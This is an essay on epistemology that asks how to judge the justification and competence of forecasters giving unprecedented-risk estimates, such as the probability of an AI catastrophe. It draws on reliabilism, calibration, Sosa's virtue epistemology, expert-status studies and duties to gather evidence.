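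Jack Lyons uses psychology to define the type as the complete set of procedures that produced the belief, together with the variables that affect how they run, such as lighting in the case of vision. Vision scientists can discover a good deal about these, but no one has a comparable account of Ben's thinking over five years. Lyons's proposal does exclude descriptions that have nothing to do with how Ben thinks. It may even exclude "technology forecasting", if Ben thinks about technology just as he thinks about everything else. Goldman similarly suggested in 1979 that the relevant types should not depend on what a belief is about. But this would leave out people's worry about Ben, that good general reasoning may work badly on this subject.

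Goldman has more recently doubted that anyone needs to identify a unique type. He imagines Henry watching his friend Geraldine sink more than 80% of her shots in basketball practice, using roughly the same technique throughout. Henry can't describe the technique in any detail, but he can tell that it is reliable. This seems right, and it explains why the generality problem seldom troubles anyone outside philosophy. But Henry knows that Geraldine is reliable because he has watched her shots go in, and his confidence would be hard to explain if she had thrown only once and he hadn't seen where the ball went.

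Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that every plausible theory of justification has to solve some version of the generality problem. His example is Sandra, a doctor who must judge whether a heart attack patient is likely to die within 30 days. She uses a simple rule that she knows is more accurate than doctors' judgments. Under this rule, a patient is at high risk if his lowest systolic blood pressure in the first 24 hours was 91 or lower, or if he is older than 62.5 and has sinus tachycardia, a rapid heartbeat. Everyone else is at low risk. Sandra's belief that her patient is at low risk seems justified because she knows the rule is reliable and knows she followed it.

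Bishop then introduces Paula, who balances her chequebook from noon until 4:55, doing a few thousand simple sums, and spends the next five minutes forming absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying they belong to a highly reliable type, the beliefs she formed between noon and five. Any theory that lets Sandra appeal to the reliability of her rule must explain why Paula can't make the same appeal. Conee (2013) answers in *The specificity of the generality problem* that Bishop's examples don't create this problem for every theory.

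Even if Bishop is right, he has shown only that reliabilism's critics share its difficulty, which makes Ben's reasoning no easier to classify. Paula is still a useful warning about Ana. "Forecasts made by Ana" is a very reliable type, but it consists of hundreds of forecasts about elections and treaties and one about AI. Her admirers reason like Paula unless they can show that the habits behind the political forecasts also produced the 0.5%. Ben's admirers need similar evidence, because summarising technical papers accurately, as he may have done for five years, is a different activity from turning them into a probability of catastrophe.

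No reply so far has won general acceptance, but the problem does more harm in some cases than in others. Almost every sensible way of classifying Smith's belief makes it reliable, so the choice hardly matters. The sensible ways of classifying Ben's have mixed or unknown success rates. A critic would do better to settle on several classifications before learning Ben's figure, and report what each implies, than to defend one as the true description of his reasoning.

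### Reliability for probabilities

So far this treats Ben's estimate as if it could simply be true or false. A credence of 15% can't be, as Tang, in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, points out, which is why reliabilists turn to scores. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, prefers calibration, an idea he traces to Frank Ramsey, to the average Brier score. His objection that the Brier score is unfair to middling credences is easiest to see in three ways of responding to coloured patches in trees:

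| What the observer sees | Credence that the bird is there | How often it is there | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 |
| Red patch, perhaps a cardinal | 0.70 | 70% | 0.21 |
| Blue patch, perhaps a blue jay | 0.60 | 95% | 0.17 |

Red patches are often berries, so a credence of 0.70 is the best possible response to one. A credence of 0.60 after seeing a blue patch is a poor response, because the bird is nearly always there. Yet the poor response gets a lower Brier score, which means a better one, than the best possible response to red. Calibration ranks them correctly, because the credences in the first two rows match the frequencies and the credence in the last row doesn't.

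Suppose one process gives a credence of 0.5% to each of many dangers, of which 0.5% come about, and another gives 15% to each of many dangers, of which 15% come about. No other single figure would give either process a better average Brier score. But those scores are about 0.005 and 0.13, and lower is better, so the first process scores more than 25 times better. If reliability meant average Brier score, people who gave low estimates would tend to look more reliable simply because they were judging unlikely events.

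On the calibration account, a credence is justified if it comes from a well-calibrated process. The main difficulty is that a process can be well calibrated while ignoring nearly all the evidence. If one in a hundred new technologies leads to a catastrophe, an analyst who gives every new technology a 1% chance of causing one is well calibrated, even if she examines none of them. On this account, her 1% for a new bicycle lock is as justified as her 1% for an engineered virus.

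Goldman describes someone who becomes calibrated by giving a credence of 0.7 to every opinion. Dunn replies that we should look at nearby worlds as well as the actual one, and that in those worlds the match between credence and frequency would usually disappear. This deals with calibration by luck but not with the analyst, because the proportion of dangerous technologies may be much the same in every nearby world.

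Tang's own proposal gives evidence a larger role. He holds that a credence is justified only if it rests on some ground, such as the sight of a red patch, and roughly equals the objective probability of the proposition given that ground. An analyst who responds to what she knows about the engineered virus will no longer assign it the same probability as the bicycle lock. But if her only ground is that the virus is a new technology, 1% still matches the probability given that ground. To rule out her credence, we have to require that the ground include the other relevant things she knows. The proposal then seems to describe good judgment of risk well. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, objects that it doesn't properly explain how one credence can be more justified than another.

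Richard Pettigrew argues in *What is justified credence?* (2017) that Dunn and Tang, properly understood, agree about which credences are justified, although Dunn starts from processes and Tang from grounds. He thinks neither account makes clear why this sort of justification is worth having, and he offers his own version, which gives the same verdicts and is meant to explain why. One possible explanation comes from the Brier score, whose expected value is best when a credence equals the probability. A person who meets Tang's condition therefore has the credence with the best expected accuracy for someone in her position.

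All these proposals need objective probabilities or frequencies, which we can get for birds by counting. For Ben, we would need the objective probability of an AI catastrophe given what he has read, which may exist. Clifton's *Reliable credence and the foundations of statistics* suggests a comparative standard, on which a statistical analysis yields justified credences if they are closer on average to the objective probabilities than those from the alternatives. This would let us rank Ana and Ben without setting a threshold for reliability. But we would still need to know roughly where the probability lies, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need to rely on either of them.

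### Where the starting probability comes from

Beddor raises a different objection to Dunn, Tang and Pettigrew. On their accounts, someone could have fully justified credences that break the rules of Bayesianism. Bayesians hold that credences should obey the laws of probability, and that people should revise them by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. People apply the rule to their starting credences, called priors, and Bayesians disagree about what makes a prior reasonable. In Beddor's example, Ira starts out certain that the moon is made of green cheese. If the laws of probability are the only constraint on priors, Ira is rational, and he must remain certain whatever consistent evidence he receives.

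Less absurd priors also cause trouble with unprecedented risks. If two people start with credences of 0.1% and 10% in an AI catastrophe, and then learn something three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, Bayes' rule moves them to about 0.3% and 25%. With a common danger, a long run of shared evidence would bring them together. With an unprecedented one, the evidence is thin, and they may disagree widely for decades even though neither has made a mistake in reasoning. The person deciding how much to discount Ana's record also had to start with a prior of his own.

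Beddor proposes that a prior is justified if it reliably tracks the world, roughly as a reliabilist requires of a belief. Ira's certainty fails this test, and so does a prior on which each green emerald someone sees makes the next one less likely to be green. The proposal is an attractive answer to a problem that Bayesians have not solved by reflection alone. It also means that one of the two people above may have been justified from the start and the other not, because of facts about the world that neither could have discovered by examining their own reasoning.

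## Competence, and how to recognise it without outcomes

Ben's method is hard to classify, so it may be easier to start with Ben himself. Ernest Sosa evaluates a belief by the competence of the person who holds it, meaning their disposition to succeed when they try, in suitable conditions. Like a reliable method, a competence can exist before anyone has checked it against outcomes, so Ben may be a competent judge of AI risk. Whether anyone could have good reason to think so depends on what a competence consists of.

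### Accurate, adroit and apt

*Knowing full well* (Sosa, 2008) begins with an archer, whose shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. Suppose she aims well, a gust blows the arrow off course, and another blows it back into the bull's-eye. Her shot is both accurate and adroit, but it hits by luck. Sosa calls a shot apt only when its accuracy manifests the archer's skill.

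Beliefs follow the same pattern. A belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. Sosa holds that the most basic kind of knowledge is apt belief. This helps him explain why knowing something is better than guessing it correctly, since in any activity success through skill is a better performance than success through luck.

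Sosa assesses degrees of belief in the same way, according to a review of his *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Ben's belief that the evidence supports a figure of roughly 15% can be true, although a credence of 15% can't. Suppose the belief is true, but a misprint in one of Ben's sources pushed his estimate up and a misprint in another pushed it down by the same amount. Ben reasoned well and reached the right figure, but he was lucky, like the archer with the two gusts. Even if we could look up the right figure, we would still have to find out how he reached it.

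### Skill, shape and situation

Sosa divides a complete competence into three parts, which a review of his book *Epistemology* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates with driving. The innermost part is the skill in the driver's brain, nerves and body, which she keeps even when asleep or drunk. She must also be in the right shape, meaning awake, sober and alert. Finally, her situation must be suitable, with a sound road and enough light. A good driver who is wide awake on a sheet of ice has the skill and the shape but not the complete competence.

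Ana's scores are evidence of her skill at weighing political evidence. Her single afternoon of reading is more like a problem of shape, because a few months of study could correct it. Ben is far better prepared, but his five years don't show how much skill he brought to them. Neither of them controls the situation, which includes how much evidence about AI catastrophe exists and whether it is misleading. If that evidence is badly misleading, even a skilled and well-prepared person will go wrong.

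### Credit for being right

Sosa's account depends on the idea of being right because of a competence. Greco (2004) tries to explain that "because" in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*. He imagines a woman who drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and a few minutes later believes that it has reached the basement. She also has a lottery ticket with a one in ten million chance of winning, and believes that it will lose. Both beliefs are true and she has excellent evidence for both, but most people would say that only the first is knowledge.

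Greco's explanation is that when we say someone knows something, we give her credit for being right. The woman is right about the rubbish because she reasoned well, whereas she is right about the lottery by chance. But she reasoned well about the lottery too, so Greco has to explain why she gets credit in only one case. He turns to the philosopher Joel Feinberg's work on blame. When people name the cause of something, they pick out one important factor among many, usually one that is abnormal or that matters to their purposes. Sparks may explain a fire in an office, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are normal. On Greco's view, a person deserves credit for a true belief only if her abilities are an important part of why she got it right.

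On this view, a forecaster who always predicts no change deserves little credit for usually being right, because change is rare. Someone who expects every new technology to end in disaster deserves just as little credit when one does. To deserve credit, they would have to adjust their predictions to what makes one technology more dangerous than another.

Sosa told Richard Marshall, in the interview *The virtue epistemologist*, that a person who learns something from a speaker may share the credit for being right with the speaker, as a football receiver shares credit for a touchdown with the quarterback. If Ana only repeated the median estimate from a survey of experts and it was right, most of the credit would belong to the experts, and her own competence would lie in choosing whom to trust.

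Greco's later example of a skilled person is the baseball player Derek Jeter. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Greco's 2010 book, *Achieving Knowledge*, Jeter is skilled because he gets hits more often than most players under the right conditions. For knowledge, however, Greco requires an ability that reaches the truth in a high enough proportion of cases. Ben could therefore be better at judging AI risk than anyone else alive and still not be right often enough to meet the standard for knowledge.

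### Knowing when to decline

Sosa's hunter, Diana, can choose her shots, unlike an archer in a competition, who has to shoot when her turn comes. Diana therefore needs a second-order competence, the ability to tell which shots are within her range. She might choose a shot sensibly and miss. She might also shoot after drinking, in a storm, and still hit through skill, because she was just sober enough and the wind happened to drop. That shot is apt, because it succeeds through skill, but she should not have taken it. Sosa calls a shot fully apt when it succeeds through skill partly because she judged her chances correctly.

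Suspending judgment is like holding back a shot. Sosa's rule is to make an attempt if and only if it would be apt, and people can break it by trying what is beyond them or by declining what they could do. An archer who never missed would not impress anyone if she shot only at targets a foot away.

Suppose someone asks Clara, an AI researcher, for the probability of an AI catastrophe and she declines to give one. Declining shows good judgment if the question really is beyond her, but timidity if she refuses every difficult question. Anyone who takes her refusal as a reason to ignore the danger is attributing to her a low estimate that she never gave, and it would be just as wrong to treat the refusal as a warning.

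Clara may be able to answer an easier question. She may have no idea whether the probability is 5% or 15% but have good grounds for thinking that it is above one in a million. Buhr, Jansen and Kiesling observe in *Manifesting One's Competences Successfully and Aptly* that whether a performance counts as apt depends heavily on how we describe it. *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue* allows for limits like Clara's. Its example is a person with normal eyesight who can tell in good light that a surface is green, but not that it is chartreuse.

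A government may still need a number. For Sosa, practical needs don't affect how well someone has judged, just as a hunter's hungry family doesn't make his reckless shot a better one. But he also distinguishes a quiz contestant who guesses, wanting only to be right, from someone who judges, and so also wants to be right through competence. *Replies to comments on Judgment and Agency* (Sosa, 2017) repeats this distinction. Clara could therefore tell the government "5%, but I'm guessing" without claiming an ability she lacks. Bayesians will point out that she must have some credence, because how much she would pay for precautions will reveal it. She can accept this and still think that no one else should rely on her credence.

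Diana learned her range from years of hits and misses. Clara has had no such feedback about AI catastrophes, so her refusal is as untested as Ben's 15%. Evidence of their competence has to come from something other than past outcomes.

### Testing the parts of the task

Examiners could test the skills that go into an estimate. To judge the risk of an AI catastrophe, Ben has to understand technical papers, find flaws in arguments and combine probabilities, and examiners can test all of these now. They could also ask him to predict the results of AI experiments that are finished but unpublished. Some tests don't require facts about AI. If Ben put the chance of a catastrophe at 20% by 2060 and 15% by 2100, he would have made a mistake whatever happens, because any catastrophe by 2060 is also a catastrophe by 2100.

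We usually learn more when someone fails such a test than when they pass it. A driver has to be able to read road signs, but someone who can read them may still be hopeless in traffic. Ben might pass every test and still weigh what he has learned badly, for example by treating a clever argument as stronger evidence than it is. The tests can rule out some kinds of incompetence, but much of the disagreement about AI risk is over how to weigh considerations that both sides understand.

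Ana's political record has an advantage, because success on related questions also tests this weighing. But she earned the record in a different situation. Years of safe driving on dry roads are good evidence of the skill a driver will bring to an icy road, but much weaker evidence that she will avoid sliding off it.

### Reputation among peers

People often look to an expert's colleagues when they can't assess the expert themselves. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, tested this practice on 123 experts in fields such as medicine, epidemiology and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Participants ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. They briefly described their backgrounds, and each privately rated everyone present, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well that person would answer questions about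 the workshop's subject.

They then answered five to ten factual questions whose answers the organisers knew, some of them from unpublished experiments. For each quantity they gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. Most then discussed their differences, and all answered again in private. The researchers measured accuracy by how far each person's best guesses were from the true values.

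The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. In every workshop, people's self-ratings closely matched their colleagues' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. More experienced people also got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, as the correlations below show. Their signs are reversed from the paper's, so a positive number means that better regarded experts were more accurate.

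| Workshop | Experts | Questions | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Melbourne | 21 | 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity, Christchurch | 24 | 10 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
| Frog ecology | 13 | 8 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

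None of the twelve correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that peer status can't identify the accurate people and that the only way to find them is to test them. The need for testing is discouraging for anyone who wants to assess Ben, but the claim about peer status is a little too strong. Eight of the twelve correlations are clearly positive, and groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to reveal a modest relationship. If we pool the six workshops and give larger groups more weight, the correlation for the second answers is about 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.36. Five to ten questions also measure a person's accuracy only roughly, which tends to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

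Reputation is therefore at best a weak guide to accuracy. A correlation of 0.18 would account for about 3% of the variation. Whether the participants already knew one another professionally made no important difference. Ben's confidence in himself would add little to his colleagues' praise, since the participants' ratings of themselves were so close to their colleagues' ratings of them. The participants were also scientists estimating quantities in their own fields, whereas Ben's colleagues have never seen anyone's estimate of AI catastrophe turn out right or wrong, so their opinion of him is probably an even weaker guide.

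Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops, and the average of a group's second answers was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its most highly regarded member.

### Consistency

A good judge should respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau use these two requirements to measure expertise in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio, or CWS, is

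CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is how much a judge's answers vary from one case to another, and inconsistency is how much they vary when the same case comes up again. Calculating the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Suppose examiners describe three imaginary futures to Ben and ask him for the probability of an AI catastrophe in each. In one, outside inspectors can halt any AI project. In another, companies inspect themselves, and in the last, nobody inspects anything. A month later the examiners present the same futures in a different order and ask again. They put the same questions to two other judges. Several measures of variation would serve. This table uses variances, calculated in percentage points:

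| | Outside inspectors | Companies inspect themselves | No inspection | Discrimination | Inconsistency | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 4%, 6% | 13%, 17% | 24%, 26% | 100 | 4 | 25 |
| An erratic judge | 5%, 15% | 10%, 20% | 15%, 25% | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |
| A judge with a false theory | 24%, 26% | 13%, 17% | 4%, 6% | 100 | 4 | 25 |

Ben's average answers to the three cases are 5, 15 and 25. Their squared distances from the overall average of 15 are 100, 0 and 100, and dividing the total by two (one less than the number of cases) gives a variance of 100. For two answers to the same case, the variance is half the squared difference between them. Ben's variances for the three cases are 2, 8 and 2, which average 4. Dividing 100 by 4 gives a ratio of 25.

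The ratio flags someone who is perfectly consistent but gives 1% in all three futures, so that her discrimination is zero. It also flags an erratic judge, whose answers vary more between sittings than between futures.

The ratio doesn't identify the judge who believes that inspections cause catastrophes by distracting engineers from safety work. Suppose he is wrong but applies his theory so steadily that his answers are Ben's in reverse order. He gets exactly the same score as Ben. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) calls the ratio a coherence criterion, because it measures how well a judge's answers fit with each other, not with the facts.

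We also can't tell from the ratio whether someone's estimates are too high or too low. If Ana's answers were all one thirtieth of Ben's, as 0.5% is of 15%, her discrimination and her inconsistency would both be 900 times smaller than his, so her ratio would still be 25.

Weiss and Shanteau treat discrimination and consistency as necessary for expertise, so a low ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is a good reason to doubt a judge. A high ratio is stronger evidence of competence in fields where mistakes soon become visible. In simulations of air traffic control, for example, controllers with high ratios made fewer errors in keeping aircraft apart. But a controller with a false theory would soon see aircraft come too close together and would have to give it up. Someone with a false theory about AI catastrophe can hold it for a whole career and may apply it more consistently every year.

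### Whether the conditions are suitable

None of this evidence settles whether Ben's competence, if he has one, extends to an event unlike any before it. This is a serious difficulty under Sosa's definition in *Reliabilism and intellectual virtue*, which describes an intellectual virtue as a disposition to be right about a certain field of questions, in certain conditions and in a certain environment. For eyesight, the environment might be the surface of the earth, within the range of variation people have met over the centuries. An unprecedented event may fall outside any such range, and a skill that has served people well may then fail without warning.

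Sosa holds that communities choose which conditions matter for judging competence, partly by what they value. Nobody tests drivers drunk and underwater, because nobody cares how well they would do. People do care about AI catastrophes, so they could decide that a good judge of risk must be able to assess them. But that decision wouldn't give anyone the ability, and the suitable conditions would be hard to specify. Drivers know from long experience that ice and darkness matter, but no one has comparable experience of what makes judgments about AI catastrophe go wrong.

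Sosa could reply that people don't have to check every condition. A basketball player in a lit gymnasium can assume that the lights will stay on, and she gets full credit for her shot even if they nearly failed. When Ana forecasts an election, she can usually assume that the country won't abolish elections first. But Sosa allows such assumptions only when nothing suggests that they are false. Someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe can't assume that familiar patterns will continue, because whether AI will break them is a large part of the question.

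*Epistemic Explanations*, Greco's review of Sosa's 2021 book of the same name, describes a case closer to Ben's. Simone is a fighter pilot whose trainers often put her in a flight simulator without telling her, and she can't distinguish it from a real aircraft. Sosa grants that when she really is flying, she knows it, though not securely, because she could so easily have been in the simulator. He adds that knowledge requires assuming that the background conditions hold. Greco doubts that this explains anything, since virtue epistemologists already accepted that such conditions could hold without anyone knowing it.

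Whichever of them is right, Ben can know that the evidence supports a figure near 15% only if the conditions actually hold, however skilful and well prepared he is. Simone's trainers can tell her afterwards whether she was flying, but no one can tell Ben whether his skills suit the question. Anyone who calls him competent to judge the risk of an AI catastrophe is therefore assuming that they do, which tests, colleagues and consistent answers can't establish. The same would be true if his five years had led him to 0.5%.

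## Conscientious inquiry as a standard

No one can show that Ben's skills suit his question, but other people can find out a good deal about how he went about answering it. Virtue responsibilists think the way he inquires matters in its own right. They agree that a good inquirer wants the truth and looks for it carefully, but disagree about whether she must also tend to find it.

### Four accounts of the good inquirer

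Lorraine Code regards epistemic responsibility as the chief intellectual virtue and derives others, such as open-mindedness and honesty, from it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that virtuous inquirers value knowing how things really are and try to do justice to whatever they study. She doesn't use this account to define knowledge. She thinks that understanding the intellectual virtues requires drawing on fiction and often settling for accurate generalisations.

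James Montmarquet's account gives a critic more to work with. His central virtue is epistemic conscientiousness, the desire to reach the truth and avoid error. A fanatic can want the truth as badly as anyone, so Montmarquet adds three groups of virtues to regulate the desire:

- Impartiality includes openness to other people's ideas and a lively sense that one may be wrong. *Epistemic ethics* gives the example of a company director who listens equally to managers and employees.
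- Sobriety restrains the "enthusiast", who so loves discovery and new ideas that he accepts what his own evidence doesn't support.
- Courage includes examining alternatives to popular beliefs and persevering against opposition until one is convinced that one is mistaken.

Courage and sobriety may conflict when someone judges an unprecedented risk. If Ben's colleagues dismiss the idea of an AI catastrophe, he needs courage to keep investigating it, and sobriety so that he doesn't mistake his excitement about a neglected idea for evidence. If his colleagues all expected a catastrophe, he would need the same courage to investigate reasons for thinking it unlikely.

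Montmarquet wanted to explain when people are to blame for acting on false beliefs. Suppose an official cancels a safety programme because she wrongly believes that the danger is negligible. On his view, she escapes moral blame only if she formed the belief through intellectual virtue. He calls such a belief justified in a subjective sense, which concerns blame. If she meets this standard, she has an excuse, though she may still have been badly wrong about the danger.

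Linda Zagzebski also requires success. Sylvan (2020), in *Responsibilism within Reason*, quotes her definition of a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" that combines a characteristic motive with reliable success in achieving its aim. An open-minded person aims to consider opposing views on their merits, and she must reliably do so. She must also reliably achieve truth and understanding, the ultimate aims of inquiry. Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief that arises from "acts of intellectual virtue", and an act qualifies only if it leads the person to a true belief.

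Her standard for justified belief is looser. A belief is justified if someone with virtuous motives and a virtuous person's understanding of the situation might hold it in similar circumstances. Sylvan objects that the virtue of an imaginary person can't explain why an actual person's belief is justified. The word "might" also makes the standard very permissive here, since virtuous people with the same thin evidence might arrive at 0.5% or 15%.

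Jason Baehr holds that intellectual virtue requires good motives but not reliable success. He defines an intellectual virtue, in a passage Fleisher quotes in *Virtuous Distinctions*, as a character trait that "contributes to its possessor's personal intellectual worth" because it involves a positive attitude to goals such as knowledge. Baehr doesn't think knowledge can be defined in terms of such traits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with the example of a person working late at night when the electricity fails. He knows at once that the lights have gone out, without having to be thorough, fair or brave. But estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe is very different from noticing that a room is dark, so character could still matter a great deal for questions like Ben's.

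### Whether a good inquirer has to succeed

Zagzebski's success requirement reintroduces reliability into a theory of character. Sylvan points out that, for Zagzebski, full virtue implies reliability, although she thinks reliability matters because virtue requires it. A critic can find out now whether Ben considers opposing views on their merits, but not whether he reliably reaches the truth about unprecedented risks. So on Zagzebski's account, no one can yet say whether his way of inquiring into such risks is fully virtuous.

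Even ordinary descriptions of character can require success. In a list of virtues for scientists, the University of Notre Dame defines carefulness as sound thinking that avoids pitfalls and mistakes. By that definition, someone who keeps making mistakes isn't careful, however hard she tries.

Virtue reliabilists go further and hold that a trait is a virtue only so far as it leads to the truth, as Madison reports in *Is Open-Mindedness Truth-Conducive?*. Montmarquet gave two arguments against this view. In the first, he imagines learning that a demon has arranged the world so that open-mindedness and care lead people away from the truth, while dogmatism and carelessness lead them to it. We wouldn't immediately conclude that Galileo had been intellectually vicious, so our admiration for him can't depend entirely on how often his traits lead to true beliefs.

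This seems right about admiration, but Ben's readers want to know whether to rely on his figure. People who discovered the demon could go on admiring Galileo and still stop relying on the conclusions of careful inquirers. (Philosophers also use a demon to attack reliabilism about justification, which is a separate question.)

Montmarquet's other argument is that Aristotle, Ptolemy, Galileo, Newton and Einstein were more or less equally virtuous as thinkers but not equally successful at reaching the truth. This shows that virtue can't be the same as actual success. A reliabilist can reply that Ptolemy had no telescope, and that with Newton's instruments and predecessors he might have done as well. The argument works only against someone who measures a thinker's virtue by counting her true beliefs.

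According to Montmarquet, traits such as impartiality are virtues because a person who desires the truth would want to have them. Presumably she would want them because she expects them to help her find it. If she learned that they didn't, it is hard to see why a desire for truth would lead her to want them. So even on his account, the case for these virtues depends on the expectation that careful inquiry helps people find the truth, and that expectation needs evidence.

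### Character traits or single acts

Critics of responsibilism also doubt whether many people have the traits it describes. Sylvan counts work by Mark Alfano, and by Lauren Olin and John Doris, among the most persuasive cases against its more ambitious versions. Their objection, known as situationism, draws on experiments in which small features of a situation change how people think. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when one actor gave the right answer. Olin and Doris also discuss findings that people are more likely to believe a statement when it is easy to read.

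Situationists conclude that hardly anyone is intellectually courageous in general. At most, people have narrow traits, such as being courageous unless everyone else in the room disagrees with them. Responsibilists then face a dilemma, because few people seem to have the broad traits worth admiring, and the narrow traits that people do have don't seem to merit much admiration.

Average results like Asch's can't show that no one has the broad traits, and responsibilists never claimed that virtue was common. But such results make it risky to infer from Ben's general reputation for courage that he was courageous in this inquiry. A better reply is to judge the inquiry itself. Nastasia Müller does this in a theory that defines virtuous traits in terms of virtuous acts. On her view, an act is virtuous if the person does what the virtue calls for out of a desire for truth or knowledge. A person is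 then open-minded if she acts open-mindedly in enough of the relevant situations.

Matthews (2025), in *Should We Take Virtuous Acts as Evaluatively and Conceptually Primary?*, objects that such acts can be flukes. He describes a lazy student who, in a moment of inspiration, wants to understand an algebra problem for its own sake and asks his teacher a good question. Müller has to call this an act of intellectual virtue, though it is out of character. Matthews thinks the student was too lucky to deserve praise, and compares him to a poor archer who happens to hit the target with a shot no one would call skilful.

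The comparison isn't exact, because the student's question comes from wanting to know the answer, even if he rarely wants to know anything, while the archer's hit doesn't come from skill. When someone is deciding how seriously to take Ben's 15% estimate, how he reached it matters more than how he usually behaves. His usual behaviour becomes important when someone has to decide whether to rely on his next estimate, or when no one can see how he reached this one.

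Matthews also argues that Müller's account of traits makes virtue depend on luck. If a demon ensured that people always failed when they tried to act open-mindedly, then on her account they would lack the trait despite the best of motives. But Müller doesn't require virtuous acts to produce true beliefs. The demon would have to stop people from considering other views, not just make their conclusions false. Others can therefore check whether someone has succeeded in Müller's sense without knowing how the future turns out.

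### What others could check

Responsibilists say more about what good inquirers are like than about how to recognise them, but their accounts suggest some signs that a critic of Ben could look for.

| Conduct | What a critic could check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking contrary evidence | Whether Ben asked people who disagree with him what to read, and read it | He consults only his weakest opponents |
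| Stating opponents' arguments fairly | Whether they accept his summary as a good statement of their view | He summarises the view well and then gives it no weight |
| Giving reasons others can examine | Whether he has published each step, with its probability and the evidence for it | He attaches exact numbers to guesses |
| Correcting errors | Whether he keeps his old estimates and explains every change | He admits only small mistakes |

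Evidence against a figure like 15% can point to a higher or a lower one. Ben therefore needs to hear from people who say 1% and from people who say 60%, and a critic should check that he has done both, not only that he has read the optimists. Ana has the same duty to be fair to both sides, and she can't have had much time for either in one afternoon.

Ben's revisions can reveal a fault even when no one knows the right answer. If he responds properly to evidence, he can't expect next year's evidence to raise his estimate on average. Suppose his estimate is 15% today and he thinks there is an even chance that it will rise to 20%. Then he must expect it to fall to 10% on average if it doesn't, because 15% is halfway between 10% and 20%. If he expects his estimate only to rise, he should already have raised it. A long series of revisions in one direction, up or down, therefore suggests that he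 has been slow to take in evidence, though a careful person can also have such a series by chance.

None of these checks reveals motives directly. Matthews notes that a person might ask good questions only to impress a friend, which would not count as virtue on any responsibilist account. Ben's motives may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether he did the work, but they matter for the parts no one can inspect, such as how hard he thought about an objection before dismissing it. The best evidence of his motives is conduct that went against his own interests, such as publicly withdrawing an argument that had made his name.

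### Whether anyone has a duty to gather more evidence

Most people would say Ana should have read more before giving a figure. Many philosophers agree only if "should" has a practical or moral sense. Evidentialists hold that a belief's justification depends entirely on the evidence the person has. On this view, if 0.5% fits what Ana learned in her afternoon, her credence is justified, however little she read. Flores and Woodard, in *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering*, set out several versions of this position. Richard Feldman treats questions about gathering evidence as moral or prudential. Thomas Kelly thinks reasons to gather evidence depend on a person's goals. Brian Hedden observes that rationality doesn't require anyone to spend the rest of their life reading Wikipedia, and Stewart Cohen thinks people who believe in such a requirement confuse rationality with curiosity.

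Richard Hall and Charles Johnson argued in 1998 that people have an epistemic duty to seek more evidence, and derived it from a duty to believe truths. Flores and Woodard find that starting point too strong, and begin with how people criticise one another. One of their examples is a woman who gets all her nutrition news from a single website that promotes fad diets. The website recommends putting coconut oil in coffee. In the example this advice is scientifically sound, but the website gives no good evidence for it. Another example is a man who reports a fall in finance jobs after reading an out-of-date magazine in a waiting room. People who learned how either of them had formed their belief would trust that person less on the subject, even if the belief was true and fitted the evidence that person had.

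Flores and Woodard argue that losing trust in someone in this way is a distinctively epistemic criticism. A person who lies may deserve moral blame, but we needn't think she is a worse judge of what is true. If we can legitimately criticise people in this way for how they gather evidence, that is a reason to think epistemic norms apply to gathering it.

They also answer Hedden's worry that the duty would never end by saying that it can give way to more important things, as can the ordinary duty to respond to evidence one already has. They cite Jane Friedman's argument that whether people ought to work out the implications of their evidence on a trivial matter depends on what else they could be doing. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, compares epistemic duties to what Kant called imperfect duties. The usual example is charity,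 where a person must give something but may choose when and to whom.

*Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* offers the most useful proposal for Ana's case. It keeps the evidentialist account of justification and adds a separate duty to acquire evidence. Ana's 0.5% can then be justified by what she knows even if she ought to have found out more. How much more she ought to have found out surely depends on what she does with the figure. An afternoon's reading is enough if she mentions it at dinner, but not if she is advising a government.

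Flores and Woodard hold that a practice of criticism is legitimate only if it helps people reach the truth or some other epistemic good. So it is fair to criticise Ana for reading too little only if further reading would probably have improved her judgment. It is easy to accept that more reading would help with most subjects, but the claim needs an argument in the case of AI catastrophe, because a person could spend years reading speculation and be no better informed about the danger.

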